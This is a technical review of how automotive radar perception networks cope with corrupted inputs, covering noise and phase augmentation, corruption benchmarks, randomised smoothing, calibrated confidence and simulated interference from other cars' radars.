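Recordings from difficult environments can also add variation to training data. The University of Waterloo thesis *Robust 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar Perception in Adversarial Environments* (2026) uses "adversarial" to mean dust, multipath and metallic reflections, with no attacker involved. It adapts lidar detectors to radars that measure height as well as range, direction and speed. The detector uses a pillar encoder for radar points and was trained first on public datasets, then on indoor recordings made for the project, which substantially improved pedestrian detection. Such recordings capture the dependence between neighbouring points that independent jitter misses, but they include only the reflections that occurred during recording.

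### Detectors that also use a camera

A radar-camera detector can seem robust to radar attacks. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested two such detectors, CRN and RADIANT, on nuScenes by changing either the radar points or the image.

| Change | CRN, mAP | RADIANT, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tests: none | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| Distance error of 200% | 0.530 | 0.365 |
| 70% of points removed | 0.559 | 0.370 |
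| 50% more points, all ghosts | 0.537 | 0.372 |
| Camera tests: none | 0.473 | 0.363 |
| Strongest Gaussian blur | 0.353 | 0.272 |

The clean scores differ between the radar and camera tests, so only the relative losses are comparable. CRN lost 8% of its mAP and RADIANT 4% under the worst radar change, while each lost about 25% when the image was blurred. The radar changes were large, since a distance error of 200% can move an object from 30 m to 90 m.

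Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the small losses to how these detectors use radar. The detector typically proposes objects from the camera image. It keeps only the radar points that match a proposal, then gives less weight to those it rates as unreliable. It therefore discards a ghost on an empty stretch of road, because the ghost matches no proposal.

This filtering is useful, but the scores do not show that the radar branch is robust, because a detector that made no use of its radar would lose nothing in these tests. Interpreting CRN's loss of 0.038 under ghost points requires knowing its mAP without radar. If that were 0.55, the radar would contribute only 0.025, and CRN would score lower with ghost points than with no radar.

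The changes were also untargeted. An attacker who knew about the matching step would place a ghost close to a real car, where the camera's proposal would let it through. The camera also had a clean image throughout the radar tests, but a car depends on its radar most in darkness, glare or fog. A stronger test would optimise the radar points against the detector while the image is dark or blurred. Networks that estimate distance use the radar's measurements more directly, and they already show some of this dependence. With a distance error of 200%, the average error of one such network, RC-PDA, rose by 21%.

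## Augmenting training data with noise and signal corruption

Image recognition libraries supply many ready-made random changes, including flips, crops and blur, that can also augment radar maps and spectrograms. Only some of them produce data that a radar could have recorded. The table lists common changes, their possible physical causes, and what else would change in a real recording.

| Change to the data | Possible cause | What else would change |
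|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Receiver noise | Weak cells would vary far more in decibels than strong ones |
| Raised background | Interference | The echoes would fluctuate too |
| Masked stretch of time | Lost frames or a blocked view | With a blocked view, receiver noise would remain |
| Masked band of speeds | Near zero, the filter for stationary objects; elsewhere, no common cause | Stationary objects would disappear |
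| Stretched or warped time | Slower or faster movement | The speeds, by the inverse factor |
| Scaled speeds | Movement at another angle to the radar | Speeds above the radar's limit would wrap around |
| Lower speed resolution | Fewer chirps per frame | Echoes would lose 3 dB relative to noise for each halving |
| Shift in range | Another distance | Echo power, in proportion to 1/R⁴ |
| Flipped speeds | Movement in the opposite direction | Any label that depends on direction |

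### Range, noise and speed

When an object moves from 20 m to 40 m, its echo loses 12 dB while the receiver noise stays the same. Shifting the map along the range axis would therefore make the distant object look as clear as the near one. Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, correct for this when they train a network to find the directions of neighbouring cars. They suppress the noise in a simulated piece of the map, scale the echo by the 1/R⁴ law, and smear it slightly to imitate leakage between cells. They have to handle the noise separately because their network divides each input by its root-mean-square value, which would cancel the scaling if it were applied to the noise as well.

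*All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) compares image-style and radar-specific augmentation. Its network was trained on objects 3.8 m away and tested on them at 6.3 m, where the 1/R⁴ law makes echoes 8.8 dB weaker. Accuracy was 39% with the original 450 images and 82% with shifted and mirrored copies. Simulated attenuation, changes in resolution, speckle noise and background shifts improved it further. The test was favourable because the software was given each object's location and the simulated distances of 1 to 12 m included the test distance.

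*Deep Radar Detector* (2019) moves targets by rotating the phase of the raw samples. A rotation that grows steadily within each chirp changes the target's range, and one that grows from chirp to chirp changes its speed. The Fourier transforms then give the moved target a realistic shape, although its strength still needs correcting. The method suits the paper's calibration recordings of known targets, but in a road recording it would move every echo by the same amount.

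Noise also has to be added before the map is converted to decibels. In a single map, receiver noise makes an empty cell vary by about 5.6 dB, but a cell 20 dB above the noise floor by only 0.6 dB. Gaussian noise added to a decibel map disturbs both equally. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (2022) warns that too much Gaussian noise changes a map's values a lot. *PECL* (2025) uses the spectrogram's energy distribution to guide the noise and preserve the main features of the movement. Real receiver noise, however, has the same average power in every cell, so it masks the faint echoes of arms and legs first.

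Stelzer, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment*, add noise to the complex Doppler spectrum before taking magnitudes. Their network estimates a train's speed from a 24 GHz radar aimed at the track bed. They set the noise power for each frame from its signal power:

P_noise = P_signal / 10^(SNR/10),

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Training starts without noise. From epoch 11, 30% of the frames get noise at an SNR of 15 to 25 dB. From epoch 26 it is 50% at 5 to 20 dB, and from epoch 41 it is 70% at −5 to 15 dB. The noise is independent in each frequency cell. Real receiver noise would be correlated between neighbouring cells here, because the software pads each frame from 1,287 to 2,048 samples before the transform.

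Augmentations that change speed can make a label wrong. Shifting a whole map by 10 m/s turns a parked car into a moving one. Flipping the speed axis turns an approaching person into a departing one. This is harmless for counting people, as in *Utilizing Explainable AI*, but it would turn a push gesture into a pull. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) therefore reverses the velocity labels along with the map. When it scales speeds up, it also wraps around any that exceed the radar's maximum measurable speed.

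The horizontal flip in image libraries is even riskier. On a spectrogram, it reverses time but leaves the sign of each speed unchanged. The result matches someone facing the other way and doing the movement backwards, so a recording labelled "sitting down" would look much like standing up. Time warping is a milder problem because it changes a movement's timing without changing its speeds, whereas someone who makes the same movement in half the time moves twice as fast.

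Copying an object to another place in the scene also requires a new radial speed. *HyperDet* (2026) calculates it for radar points as

v′ = v (u · u′),

where u and u′ are unit vectors from the radar to the old and new positions. A car approaching at 10 m/s from straight ahead gets 5 m/s when the software moves it 60 degrees to the side. The formula assumes no sideways motion, because a single radar return does not measure it. A car crossing straight ahead at 10 m/s has a radial speed of zero and keeps it after the move, although with the same heading its true radial speed would be 8.7 m/s.

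Radar data can be augmented by changing the signal's phase, which has no equivalent in photographs. At 77 GHz, moving an object by 1 mm shifts the phase of its echo by about 185 degrees. Applying the same random phase shift to every antenna, as *Towards Foundational Models* does, is therefore harmless. *Bootstrapping Autonomous Driving Radars with Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) randomises phase before combining the antenna signals and drops some antenna pairs to simulate partial sensor failure. Phase differences between antennas carry the direction of an echo, so separate shifts for each antenna must be small when the network needs to locate objects.

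### Nine corruptions on two datasets

Zhou, Yu and colleagues tested such training on the Glasgow indoor recordings and on 77 GHz recordings of people in water. The second dataset has about 600 clips for each of five activities: floating, struggling, backstroke, breaststroke and freestyle. The trained networks then classified recordings with nine simulated corruptions.

| Corruption | Change | Levels |
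|---|---|---|
| Time resolution | Another length of Fourier window | 0.125 to 2 times a base of 128 |
| Time drop | Missing time steps | 10 to 50 steps |
| Time scaling | Stretched or compressed recording | 0.5 to 1.7 times the length |
| Time masking | A blank stretch | 50 to 90% of a base value set for each activity |
| Speed resolution | Fewer Fourier points | 64, 32 or 16 instead of 128 |
| Speed jitter | Shuffled neighbouring cells | Kernel sizes of 2 to 6 cells |
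| Speed scaling | Stretched or compressed speed axis | 0.125 to 2 times |
| Raised background | Stronger cells around the movement | SNR lower by 5 to 30 dB |
| Gaussian noise | Noise over the whole spectrogram | SNR of 5 to 15 dB, for an assumed signal power of 0 dBW |

The study sets severity by three rules. Physical limits govern scaling and resolution. For changes that break up local structure, it uses the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. For changes in strength, it uses the SNR. A CFAR detector divides the spectrogram into movement and background, and the SNR is

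SNR = 10 log₁₀(mean power of movement cells / mean power of background cells).

Some of the published levels do not fit these rules. The study limits walking speed to between 1.0 and 1.6 m/s, but compressing a recording to half its length would raise a speed of 1.3 m/s to 2.6 m/s. The study also describes the speed scaling as slight, although a factor of 0.125 corresponds to someone moving at 83 degrees to the radar's line of sight.

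For each corruption i, the corruption error compares a network's errors with those of a baseline, summed over severity levels l:

CEᵢ = Σₗ (1 − Accᵢₗ) / Σₗ (1 − Accᵢₗ^base).

The mean over all N corruptions is the mean corruption error, mCE = (1/N) Σᵢ CEᵢ. The relative version counts only the loss from each network's own clean accuracy:

relative mCE = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σₗ (Acc_clean − Accᵢₗ) / Σₗ (Acc_clean^base − Accᵢₗ^base) ].

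Suppose the baseline is 95% accurate on clean data and 80% and 60% accurate at two severity levels. A hardened network scores 90%, 85% and 70%. Its corruption error is (15 + 30)/(20 + 40) = 0.75, while its relative error is (5 + 20)/(15 + 35) = 0.5. The relative score looks better partly because the hardened network's clean accuracy is lower than the baseline's.

The baseline was a ResNet-18 convolutional network with ordinary training. Adversarial training used 20-step PGD. Image augmentation varied brightness and contrast, cropped the spectrogram and sometimes blurred it. SpecAugment, a method from speech recognition, warped time by up to 40 steps and masked up to 15% of the speeds and half of the time axis.

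| ResNet-18 with | Indoor mCE | Indoor relative mCE | Aquatic mCE | Aquatic relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Image augmentation | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| SpecAugment | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Cadence-velocity diagram as input | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.71 | 1.95 |

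SpecAugment has the lowest mCE indoors, and the combination has the lowest in the water. Indoors, the combination made more errors than the baseline on time scaling (1.23 times as many), time drop (1.22) and time resolution (1.49), although Zhou, Yu and colleagues write that it improves robustness in every category. Image augmentation may have caused some of these extra errors. Used alone indoors, it reduced errors with a raised background to 0.20 times the baseline but increased those from time drop, time resolution and time masking to between 1.19 and 1.26 times the baseline.

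SpecAugment has an advantage in this comparison because it trains with time masking, which is also one of the nine tests. Without that test, adversarial training would do better indoors, with an mCE of 0.67 against 0.73 for SpecAugment, and slightly worse in the water, with 0.80 against 0.79. Time masking is the only corruption on which adversarial training did worse than the baseline, with an error of 1.17 indoors. Removing a long stretch of a recording is a much larger change than the adversarial budget of ε = 0.1 allows, so the training examples never included anything similar.

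The study found that PGD training can help with noise, scaling and missing data, but it did not measure the trained networks' accuracy under PGD or any other attack.

### Why the cadence-velocity diagram did badly

The cadence-velocity diagram performed well against PGD in Czerkawski and colleagues' experiments, but here it increased errors by 30% indoors and 71% in the water. The diagram is insensitive to time shifts, but most corruptions along the time axis change the repetition rates it records. Stretching a recording by a factor of 1.7 moves a peak at 1 Hz to 0.59 Hz, and masking part of the recording spreads the peak over neighbouring rates.

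The individual scores fit this explanation. With the diagram as input, errors from time scaling were 1.62 times the baseline's indoors and 3.31 times in the water, where many clips contain only part of a stroke. With a raised background, errors were only 0.28 and 0.63 times the baseline's. The study concludes that the diagram gave marginal gains indoors, but the mCE of 1.30 it reports contradicts this.

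### From simulated corruption to another radar

ResNet-18 often relied on the background instead of the movement. Saliency maps, which mark the cells that most influence a prediction, showed this most clearly for floating. Training with all three methods made the network rely more on the movement. Reliance on the background is likely to cause errors when the radar or the room changes, and the nine corruptions only partly imitate such changes.

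Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*, tested such a change with real recordings. They trained all the weights of a network pre-trained on photographs on the Glasgow data, where it reached 94.0% accuracy on new people. They then froze the network and fitted a new output layer to ten labelled examples per activity from another radar, at 9.8 GHz. It reached 30.9% accuracy on the five activities the datasets share. The same network without the Glasgow training reached 63.9%, so training every weight on one radar's data had made the features less useful for the other.

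Changing the direction of movement also reduced accuracy. When networks trained on people moving towards or away from the radar were tested on people moving from right to left, the best accuracy without new labelled examples was 47.2%. High accuracy on the Glasgow data is therefore a poor guide to performance on another radar, and the same may be true of a low mCE. Chelouche and colleagues used no augmentation, so their results do not show whether it would have helped.

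### Why random noise misses a chosen perturbation

An attacker chooses the direction of a perturbation, and random noise almost never points that way. Think of a map with d cells as a point in d-dimensional space. A noise pattern of length L has d components whose squares add up to L². Since no direction is special, each squared component averages L²/d, and the component along any fixed direction is typically

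L/√d.

A map of 128 by 128 cells has d = 16,384 and √d = 128, so less than 1% of the noise's length points along the gradient. To raise the loss as much as an attack with an L2 norm of 0.5, the noise would need a norm of about 64. That is a standard deviation of 0.5 per cell, or 30 dB on the 60 dB map used in earlier examples.

Drawing more noise patterns barely helps, because the component in the attacker's direction exceeds five standard deviations only about once in 3.5 million draws. This calculation treats the loss as linear, which is reasonable for small changes. With an L∞ budget, the attacker's advantage is just as large if the gradient is spread evenly over the map, and smaller if only a few cells matter.

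Networks trained with noise can fail even on disturbances that were not adversarially optimised. The network Stelzer and colleagues trained to estimate train speed had an average error of 0.15 to 0.35 m/s across all the noise levels they tested. When they added one false peak with 60% of the spectrum's original energy, the average error rose to 12.5 m/s. Noise of the same energy confined to at most nine neighbouring frequency cells raised it to 19.4 m/s. The training noise had always filled all 2,048 cells, so the network had learned to handle a raised noise floor but not a strong local disturbance.

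The 1/√d argument depends on the attacker being able to change every cell independently. A single ghost has only the four parameters described earlier, and random sampling can cover their plausible values fairly densely. Training on randomly generated radio signals is therefore likely to prepare a network better for an attack from a transmitter than training on random changes to cells.

### What noise can guarantee

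Noise can provide a guarantee if the classifier also uses it after training. In randomised smoothing, the software makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in every value and at least a fraction p > ½ of all possible noisy copies get the same label, no change with an L2 norm below

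R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a flat boundary between two classes. A perturbation of length r straight towards it lowers the share of correct votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R.

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.128. On the 60 dB map, this allows a change of 7.7 dB in one cell, or 0.06 dB in every cell. The false target 40 dB above the floor, described earlier, has a norm of 2.0, about 16 times the certified radius. The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of noisy copies. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of only 0.38.

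For complex data, the guarantee can be expressed as a limit on the ghost's power. If the defence adds noise with standard deviation σ to both the real and imaginary parts, the average noise power is 2σ² per cell. At p = 0.9, the guarantee covers a ghost confined to one cell only if its power is below R² = 1.64σ², which is 0.9 dB below the noise whatever the value of σ. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the limit rises to 8.6 dB above the noise, only slightly more than the 7 dB at which a CFAR detector with α = 5 would report a target. Classifying so many copies of every frame would also be far too slow for a car.

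### Confident errors on corrupted spectra

A network that fails on corrupted data does less harm if its confidence also falls, because the car can then rely more on other sensors. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* that the confidence of automotive radar classifiers hardly falls in such cases. Their test car drove past seven kinds of stationary object, including cars, bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs, and a convolutional network classified sections of the range-angle spectra.

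The network was 81.7% accurate on another drive through the training scene, but 59.4% accurate in a new scene with some different objects. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.82 and 0.85, respectively. Accuracy fell to 75.85%, 51.31% and 37.33% at three increasing levels of artificial corruption of the spectra, while confidence stayed high. The network was also very confident when classifying kinds of objects absent from its training data.

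Recalibration adjusts the network's confidences without retraining it. In the new scene, the best method lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.85 to 0.62. It also reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.307 to 0.134, and left accuracy unchanged.

The same group later changed the training labels instead. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, soften each label by an amount that grows with distance:

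ε_R = 1 − exp(−α (R − r_min)/(r_max − r_min)).

Here ε_R is the share of the label's weight that the software spreads over the classes, R is the object's distance, and r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest distances in the training data. With α = 0.5, the nearest object keeps its full label and the farthest has 39% of its weight spread out. A second version spreads more weight when the received power is low, instead of when the object is far away. In the new scene, now with objects up to 43 m away, this version reduced the calibration error from 0.227 to 0.036 and the confidence in wrong answers from 0.67 to 0.45, and accuracy rose by one percentage point. It also had the best calibration on corrupted spectra.

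Soft labels would be a sensible addition to noise augmentation. If the added noise masks a pedestrian's echo, the full label "pedestrian" trains the network to classify noise as a pedestrian with high confidence. The power-based formula would make the label harder instead of softer, because added noise raises the average power, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) would be a better basis.

In a 2026 study of uncertainty as a warning sign, Kulkarni and Reddy trained three networks on simulated data and included the disagreement between them in the uncertainty estimate. The standard deviation of the estimated direction was 4 to 10 degrees for normal data, but rose to as much as 80 degrees for weak echoes with altered phase, leakage and extra noise. They compare this disturbance to multipath, but real multipath adds a delayed copy of the echo, while their phase change rotates every cell by the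 same angle. Part of the rise may therefore come from an unwanted sensitivity to absolute phase.

Stelzer and colleagues check whether a measured spectrum is plausible. A second network predicts the expected spectrum and its variance for each of 1,389 possible speeds, and the software selects the speed whose prediction best fits the measurement. With the strong false peak, this speed was wrong by 0.46 m/s on average, compared with 12.5 m/s for the ordinary estimate. The difference between the two speeds had a correlation of 0.993 with the ordinary estimate's error.

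A poor best fit indicates a corrupted frame. Frames with false peaks fit worse than clean frames at least 96.5% of the time. When the whole spectrum shifted by four frequency cells, the figure fell to 75%, because a shifted spectrum looks much like a normal one at another speed. An attacker who can imitate a complete, consistent echo would be similarly hard to detect.

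## Augmenting training data with simulated radar interference

Interference from another car's radar follows a simple formula, so software can add it to existing recordings. Receiver noise is a poor substitute because it fills a whole recording, whereas interference comes in short bursts that leave patterns in the range-Doppler map. In *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025), augmentation with Gaussian noise and random rotation lowered a radar detector's accuracy.

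### How another radar's chirp enters the beat signal

An echo has the same slope as the radar's own chirp, so the mixer turns it into a steady tone. Another radar's chirp usually has a different slope, and the difference between the two frequencies changes steadily. If the slopes are S₁ and S₂ and the chirps cross at time t₀, the difference at time t is (S₁ − S₂)(t − t₀). The low-pass filter passes the signal only while this difference lies between −B and B, where B is now the bandwidth of the filter and not of the chirp. The interference therefore lasts for

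2B/|S₁ − S₂|.

If the two radars' chirps have slopes of 30 and 20 MHz per microsecond and the receiver has a 10 MHz band, the interference lasts 2 × 10/(30 − 20) = 2 µs, or 5% of a 40 µs chirp.

Ristea, Anghel and Ionescu (2020), in *Estimating the Magnitude and Phase of Automotive Radar Signals*, write the interference as a term added to the tones of the echoes:

A · exp(jπ(S₁ − S₂)(t − t₀)²).

The complex amplitude A sets its strength and phase, and the term is zero outside those 2 µs. Each crossing adds another such term.

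### Raised floors, ridges and ghosts

A short burst of interference contains many frequencies, so the range FFT spreads it over many distances. If the burst comes at a different moment in each chirp, the Doppler FFT also spreads it over many speeds, which raises the noise floor across the whole range-Doppler map. According to *Complex Signal Denoising and Interference Mitigation for Automotive Radar* (2019), the most common form of interference is between radars with different settings, and it mainly reduces the number of objects the radar detects.

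In the earlier example, an incoherent signal from 50 m away that filled the whole recording raised the floor by about 31 dB. If the signal is in the band for only 5% of each chirp, its average power is 13 dB lower and the floor rises by 18 dB. A pedestrian at 50 m whose echo is 10 dB weaker than the car's is still 12 dB above the new floor. At 70 m the echo is another 6 dB weaker, so a CFAR detector with a 7 dB threshold misses the pedestrian.

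In *Resource-efficient Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation*, Rock, Roth and colleagues (2022) combined recorded interference with a recording of a bus about 35 m away. The interference lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from about 22 dB to 10 dB.

When the two radars' chirp slopes are nearly equal, such as 30 and 29.9 MHz per microsecond, the interference stays in the band for the whole chirp, but its frequency drifts by 4 MHz. One range cell is 25 kHz wide, so the signal spreads over 160 cells. It fits into a single cell only if the slopes differ by no more than about 0.002%. The second radar's chirp must also arrive within a third of a microsecond of the first, or the filter removes it. If both conditions hold throughout the frame, the interference appears as a ghost target.

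*Radar-STDA* simulated seven combinations of settings:

| Interfering chirp compared with the radar's own | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Identical | Ghost target |
| Twice the bandwidth and twice the duration | Ghost target |
| Identical, but 20 MHz lower | Little effect |
| Twice the duration | Ridge |
| Twice the bandwidth | Ridge |
| 1.1 times the duration | Raised floor |
| 1.1 times the duration and twice the bandwidth | Raised floor |

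Doubling both bandwidth and duration leaves the chirp slope unchanged, which explains the second ghost. A ridge forms when the two radars' chirps cross at the same point each time. The interference burst then repeats regularly, so the Doppler FFT concentrates it at a few speeds, although it still covers many distances. With 1.1 times the duration, the crossing point moves from chirp to chirp.

### Adding interference to a recording

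The best place to add interference is the sampled beat signal, before any FFT, because the radar's normal processing then produces the floors, ridges and ghosts. The procedure for one training frame is:

1. Load the raw samples, and leave a share of the frames unaltered so that the network also trains on clean data.
2. Draw the number of interfering radars.
3. For each one, draw a starting frequency, a bandwidth and a chirp duration. The last two give the slope.
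4. Draw a start time, and follow both radars' chirps through the frame to find every crossing.
5. Draw a distance, and calculate the received power from the one-way law.
6. Add the bursts, apply the receiver's filter, and clip any value that exceeds the converter's range.
7. Process the result exactly like a real recording.
8. Check whether the labels still fit.

In step 4, drawing a separate random crossing time for each chirp would produce raised floors but almost never a ridge.

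Ristea and colleagues built ARIM-v2, a dataset of 144,000 simulated signals. Oswald and Pernkopf (2026) simulated a dataset of 250 whole frames in *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform*.

| Quantity | ARIM-v2 | Oswald and Pernkopf |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each example | One chirp | 128 chirps |
| The radar's own chirp | 1.6 GHz in 25.6 µs | 0.25 GHz in 12.8 µs |
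| Interfering radars | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Interfering slope, relative to the radar's own | 0 to 1.5 | About 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Strength | Signal-to-interference ratio of −5 to 40 dB | Up to 80 dB between interferers |
| Objects | 1 to 4 | 0 to 20 |

ARIM-v2 has two limitations as training data for a detector. Each sample is a single chirp, so a detector can't learn from it how interference changes from chirp to chirp. The interference may also be too weak. If the ratio compares received powers, the strongest interference is 5 dB above the echoes, while the direct signal in the earlier example was 35 dB above the car's echo.

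Randomly drawn slopes also produce hardly any ghost targets. If slopes were spread evenly over ARIM-v2's range, only about eight of its 120,000 training signals would contain an interfering chirp whose slope matches the radar's own closely enough for the interference to stay in one range cell. A designer who wants ghost targets in the training data has to choose matching slopes deliberately.

Researchers simulate interference because paired recordings with and without it are hard to obtain. Rock and colleagues checked their simulation against one measurement of real interference, after fitting the unknown parameters to that measurement. The simulated bursts had roughly the right position, length and shape. Their outline differed, mainly because the phase response of the analogue filters was unknown, but simulated and measured interference were hard to tell apart in the range-Doppler map.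 The simulation can therefore reproduce real interference once its parameters are fitted, but this check does not test whether randomly drawn parameters resemble those in traffic.

Oswald and Pernkopf note that their simulation also omits reflections of the interfering signal, phase noise, imperfect filters and receiver overload. A very strong signal overloads the receiver and creates chirps that were never transmitted. The clipping in step 6 crudely imitates this overload.

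### Keeping or changing the labels

Interference doesn't move or remove any real object, so the original labels remain correct. However, if it raises the noise floor enough to hide a pedestrian, keeping the label encourages false alarms, as it does with heavy added noise. Deleting the label is worse, because it trains the detector to treat areas with interference as empty.

The software has the clean signal and the interference separately, so it can calculate how far each object's signal still rises above the noise floor. A sensible rule is to keep the object's label if this contrast is sufficient and otherwise to leave the object out of the loss, so that detecting or missing it does not affect training. A network that takes several frames as input can be trained with more of the labels, because an object hidden in one frame may be visible in an earlier one. A ghost object gets no label and,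 as with adversarial examples, belongs in the training data only if something distinguishes it from a real car.

### When a dataset has no raw samples

Many datasets store only processed data, but if they store complex range-Doppler maps, simulated interference can still be added with little loss of accuracy. The FFT of a sum is the sum of the FFTs, so software can process the interference alone, with the same window and scaling, and add the result to the map. This omits only clipping and other non-linear effects in the receiver.

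Magnitude maps omit phase, which determines whether two waves reinforce or weaken each other. If an echo has magnitude 1 and the interference has magnitude 0.5, the magnitude of their sum can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Adding the magnitudes always gives 1.5, so the network never learns that interference can weaken an echo. A reasonable approximation is to give each echo a random phase, add the complex interference and take the magnitude of the sum.

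As with noise, the software first has to convert a decibel map back to a linear scale, because interference mostly raises the weak cells.

Point clouds allow only a rough simulation of interference, because they lack the cells that CFAR rejected. The software can delete points that would fall below the raised noise floor, using the σ/r⁴ rule that Morales and Habibi apply to noise. Raising the floor by 18 dB reduces the maximum range at which the radar can detect a given object from 100 m to about 35 m. Interference might also have produced false points in the missing cells, and the software has to invent these. A dataset with raw samples is therefore a better starting point when there is a choice. *Radar-STDA* used one such dataset, RaDICaL, to generate 384,769 range-Doppler maps.

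### Cleaning the signal with a network

Most research on interference uses simulated data to train a separate network that cleans the signal before detection. The usual baseline is zeroing, which sets the disturbed samples to zero. In the first example, this removes 5% of each echo. The zeroed gap also varies from chirp to chirp, so the echoes fluctuate in strength. Oswald and Pernkopf show that the Doppler FFT turns this fluctuation into false peaks.

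In the earlier *Fully Convolutional Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (2020), Ristea and colleagues gave a convolutional network the spectrogram of a single chirp, where echoes appear as horizontal lines and interference as slanted ones. The network outputs a clean range profile. It raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the strongest target by an average of 13.1 dB, compared with 5.4 dB for zeroing. The area under the detection curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.972 for the network, 0.951 for zeroing and 0.978 for the clean signals.

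That network outputs only magnitudes, so the radar can't calculate speeds from them. The later network also recovers the phase, with an average error of 6.6 degrees, compared with 12.6 for zeroing. Among its successors, *RIMformer* (2024) uses a transformer, and *Radar-STDA* uses the two previous range-Doppler maps to help clean the current one.

Such a network can be small enough for a radar chip. Rock and colleagues trained three-layer networks with between 504 and 2,880 parameters. All of them had F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.90 for detection, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. Storing one network's values in 8 bits instead of 32 cut its memory from 870 to 218 kB and lowered its score by only 0.002.

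A cleaner signal does not always lead to better detection. In *End-to-End Training of Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation*, Oswald, Toth and colleagues (2023) added simulated interference to recordings from city streets and trained the same kind of network towards three training targets. For the first, they trained through the CFAR detector, replacing its yes-or-no decision with a smooth function. The table gives the best F1 score for each training target and the squared error in magnitude of the network that achieved it.

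| Training target | F1 score | Error in magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR detections on the clean map | 0.921 | 148,641 |
| Magnitudes of the clean map | 0.835 | 11,600 |
| Complex values of the clean map | 0.712 | 26,438 |
| Zeroing, without a network | 0.655 | 184,397 |

The network with the best detections had nearly 13 times the error of the one trained on magnitudes. It had learned to keep peaks above the CFAR threshold rather than restore the echoes. This suits a radar that outputs a point cloud. A neural classifier that takes the whole map might do badly with the distorted echoes, in which case a designer would have to train the cleaning network through that classifier.

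The F1 score here measures agreement with CFAR's detections on the clean map, within a tolerance of a few cells, so the network is not penalised for missing objects that CFAR missed without interference.

### Generative models and the fractional Fourier transform

Supervised cleaning networks need pairs of clean and disturbed signals. In *Deep Generative Models for Bayesian Inference on High-Rate Sensor Data*, Stevens, Overdevest and colleagues (2025) describe a method that trains only on examples of interference. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The method estimates the echoes and the interference together, adjusting both after each step so that their sum matches the received signal. It needs no network for the echoes because it assumes that only a few distances contain an object.

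The published radar example has a single target, so it doesn't show how well the method preserves a pedestrian next to a truck. Speed is another obstacle, because car radars must report every 40 to 100 ms and diffusion models are slow. Stevens and colleagues describe ways to accelerate them, but the 25-fold speedup they cite comes from heart ultrasound.

Oswald and Pernkopf avoid neural networks, "since their robustness has not yet been proven in this application". They use the fractional Fourier transform, which can be pictured as rotating the spectrogram. An ordinary Fourier transform rotates it by 90 degrees and turns a steady tone into a peak. A chirp becomes a peak at some other angle. Their algorithm tries 113 angles, finds the highest peak, and sets it to zero if it stands at least 20 dB above its surroundings. It repeats this until no such peak remains.

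On their simulated frames, the algorithm outperformed zeroing and the other signal-processing methods on every measure. They have not yet compared it with a neural network, so the results support their caution about networks only indirectly. The algorithm deliberately searches only up to 80 degrees, because at 90 degrees it would delete real objects. It therefore misses interference with nearly the same slope as the radar's own chirp.

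All of these methods reach a limit in dense traffic. In *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that with many interferers, echoes and interference overlap too much for software to separate them fully. They propose that each radar vary the frequency and start time of its chirps to avoid the other radars' signals. Training data for such a radar should include the same variations, since they change where interfering chirps cross its own.

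### Training the detector itself

Instead of cleaning the data, developers can train the detector directly on disturbed data. This needs no extra computation in the car, and the detector learns to work with whatever traces remain. No published study appears to have trained the same automotive detector with and without simulated interference and compared the results, so the benefit for cars is unknown.

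Related studies offer only indirect evidence. *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (2026) summed pairs of recorded echo segments to create training examples with several targets, which substantially raised the probability of detection at the same false alarm rate. The added signals were echoes, not interference, but the result supports mixing signals rather than editing finished maps.

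*RadYOLOLet* (2023) trained networks to find radar signals in a shared radio band, using 10,000 recordings, half of which contained interference from a communication signal. One of its tests used only recordings without interference. A car detector trained on frames with interference also needs such a test, since it could become worse on clean data. Keeping enough clean frames in the training set and sampling new interference in every epoch should reduce this risk.

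Cleaning has better evidence from real measurements, though not from cars. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Polyphase-Code Artifacts in 5G NR ISAC*, used a network to remove stripes from range-velocity maps made with 5G mobile equipment, which raised the probability of detection from 79.6% to 98.9%. The stripes came from imperfections in the system itself, which are probably more regular than interference from passing cars. Li and colleagues also warn that learned methods often need retuning or even redesigning for a new environment.

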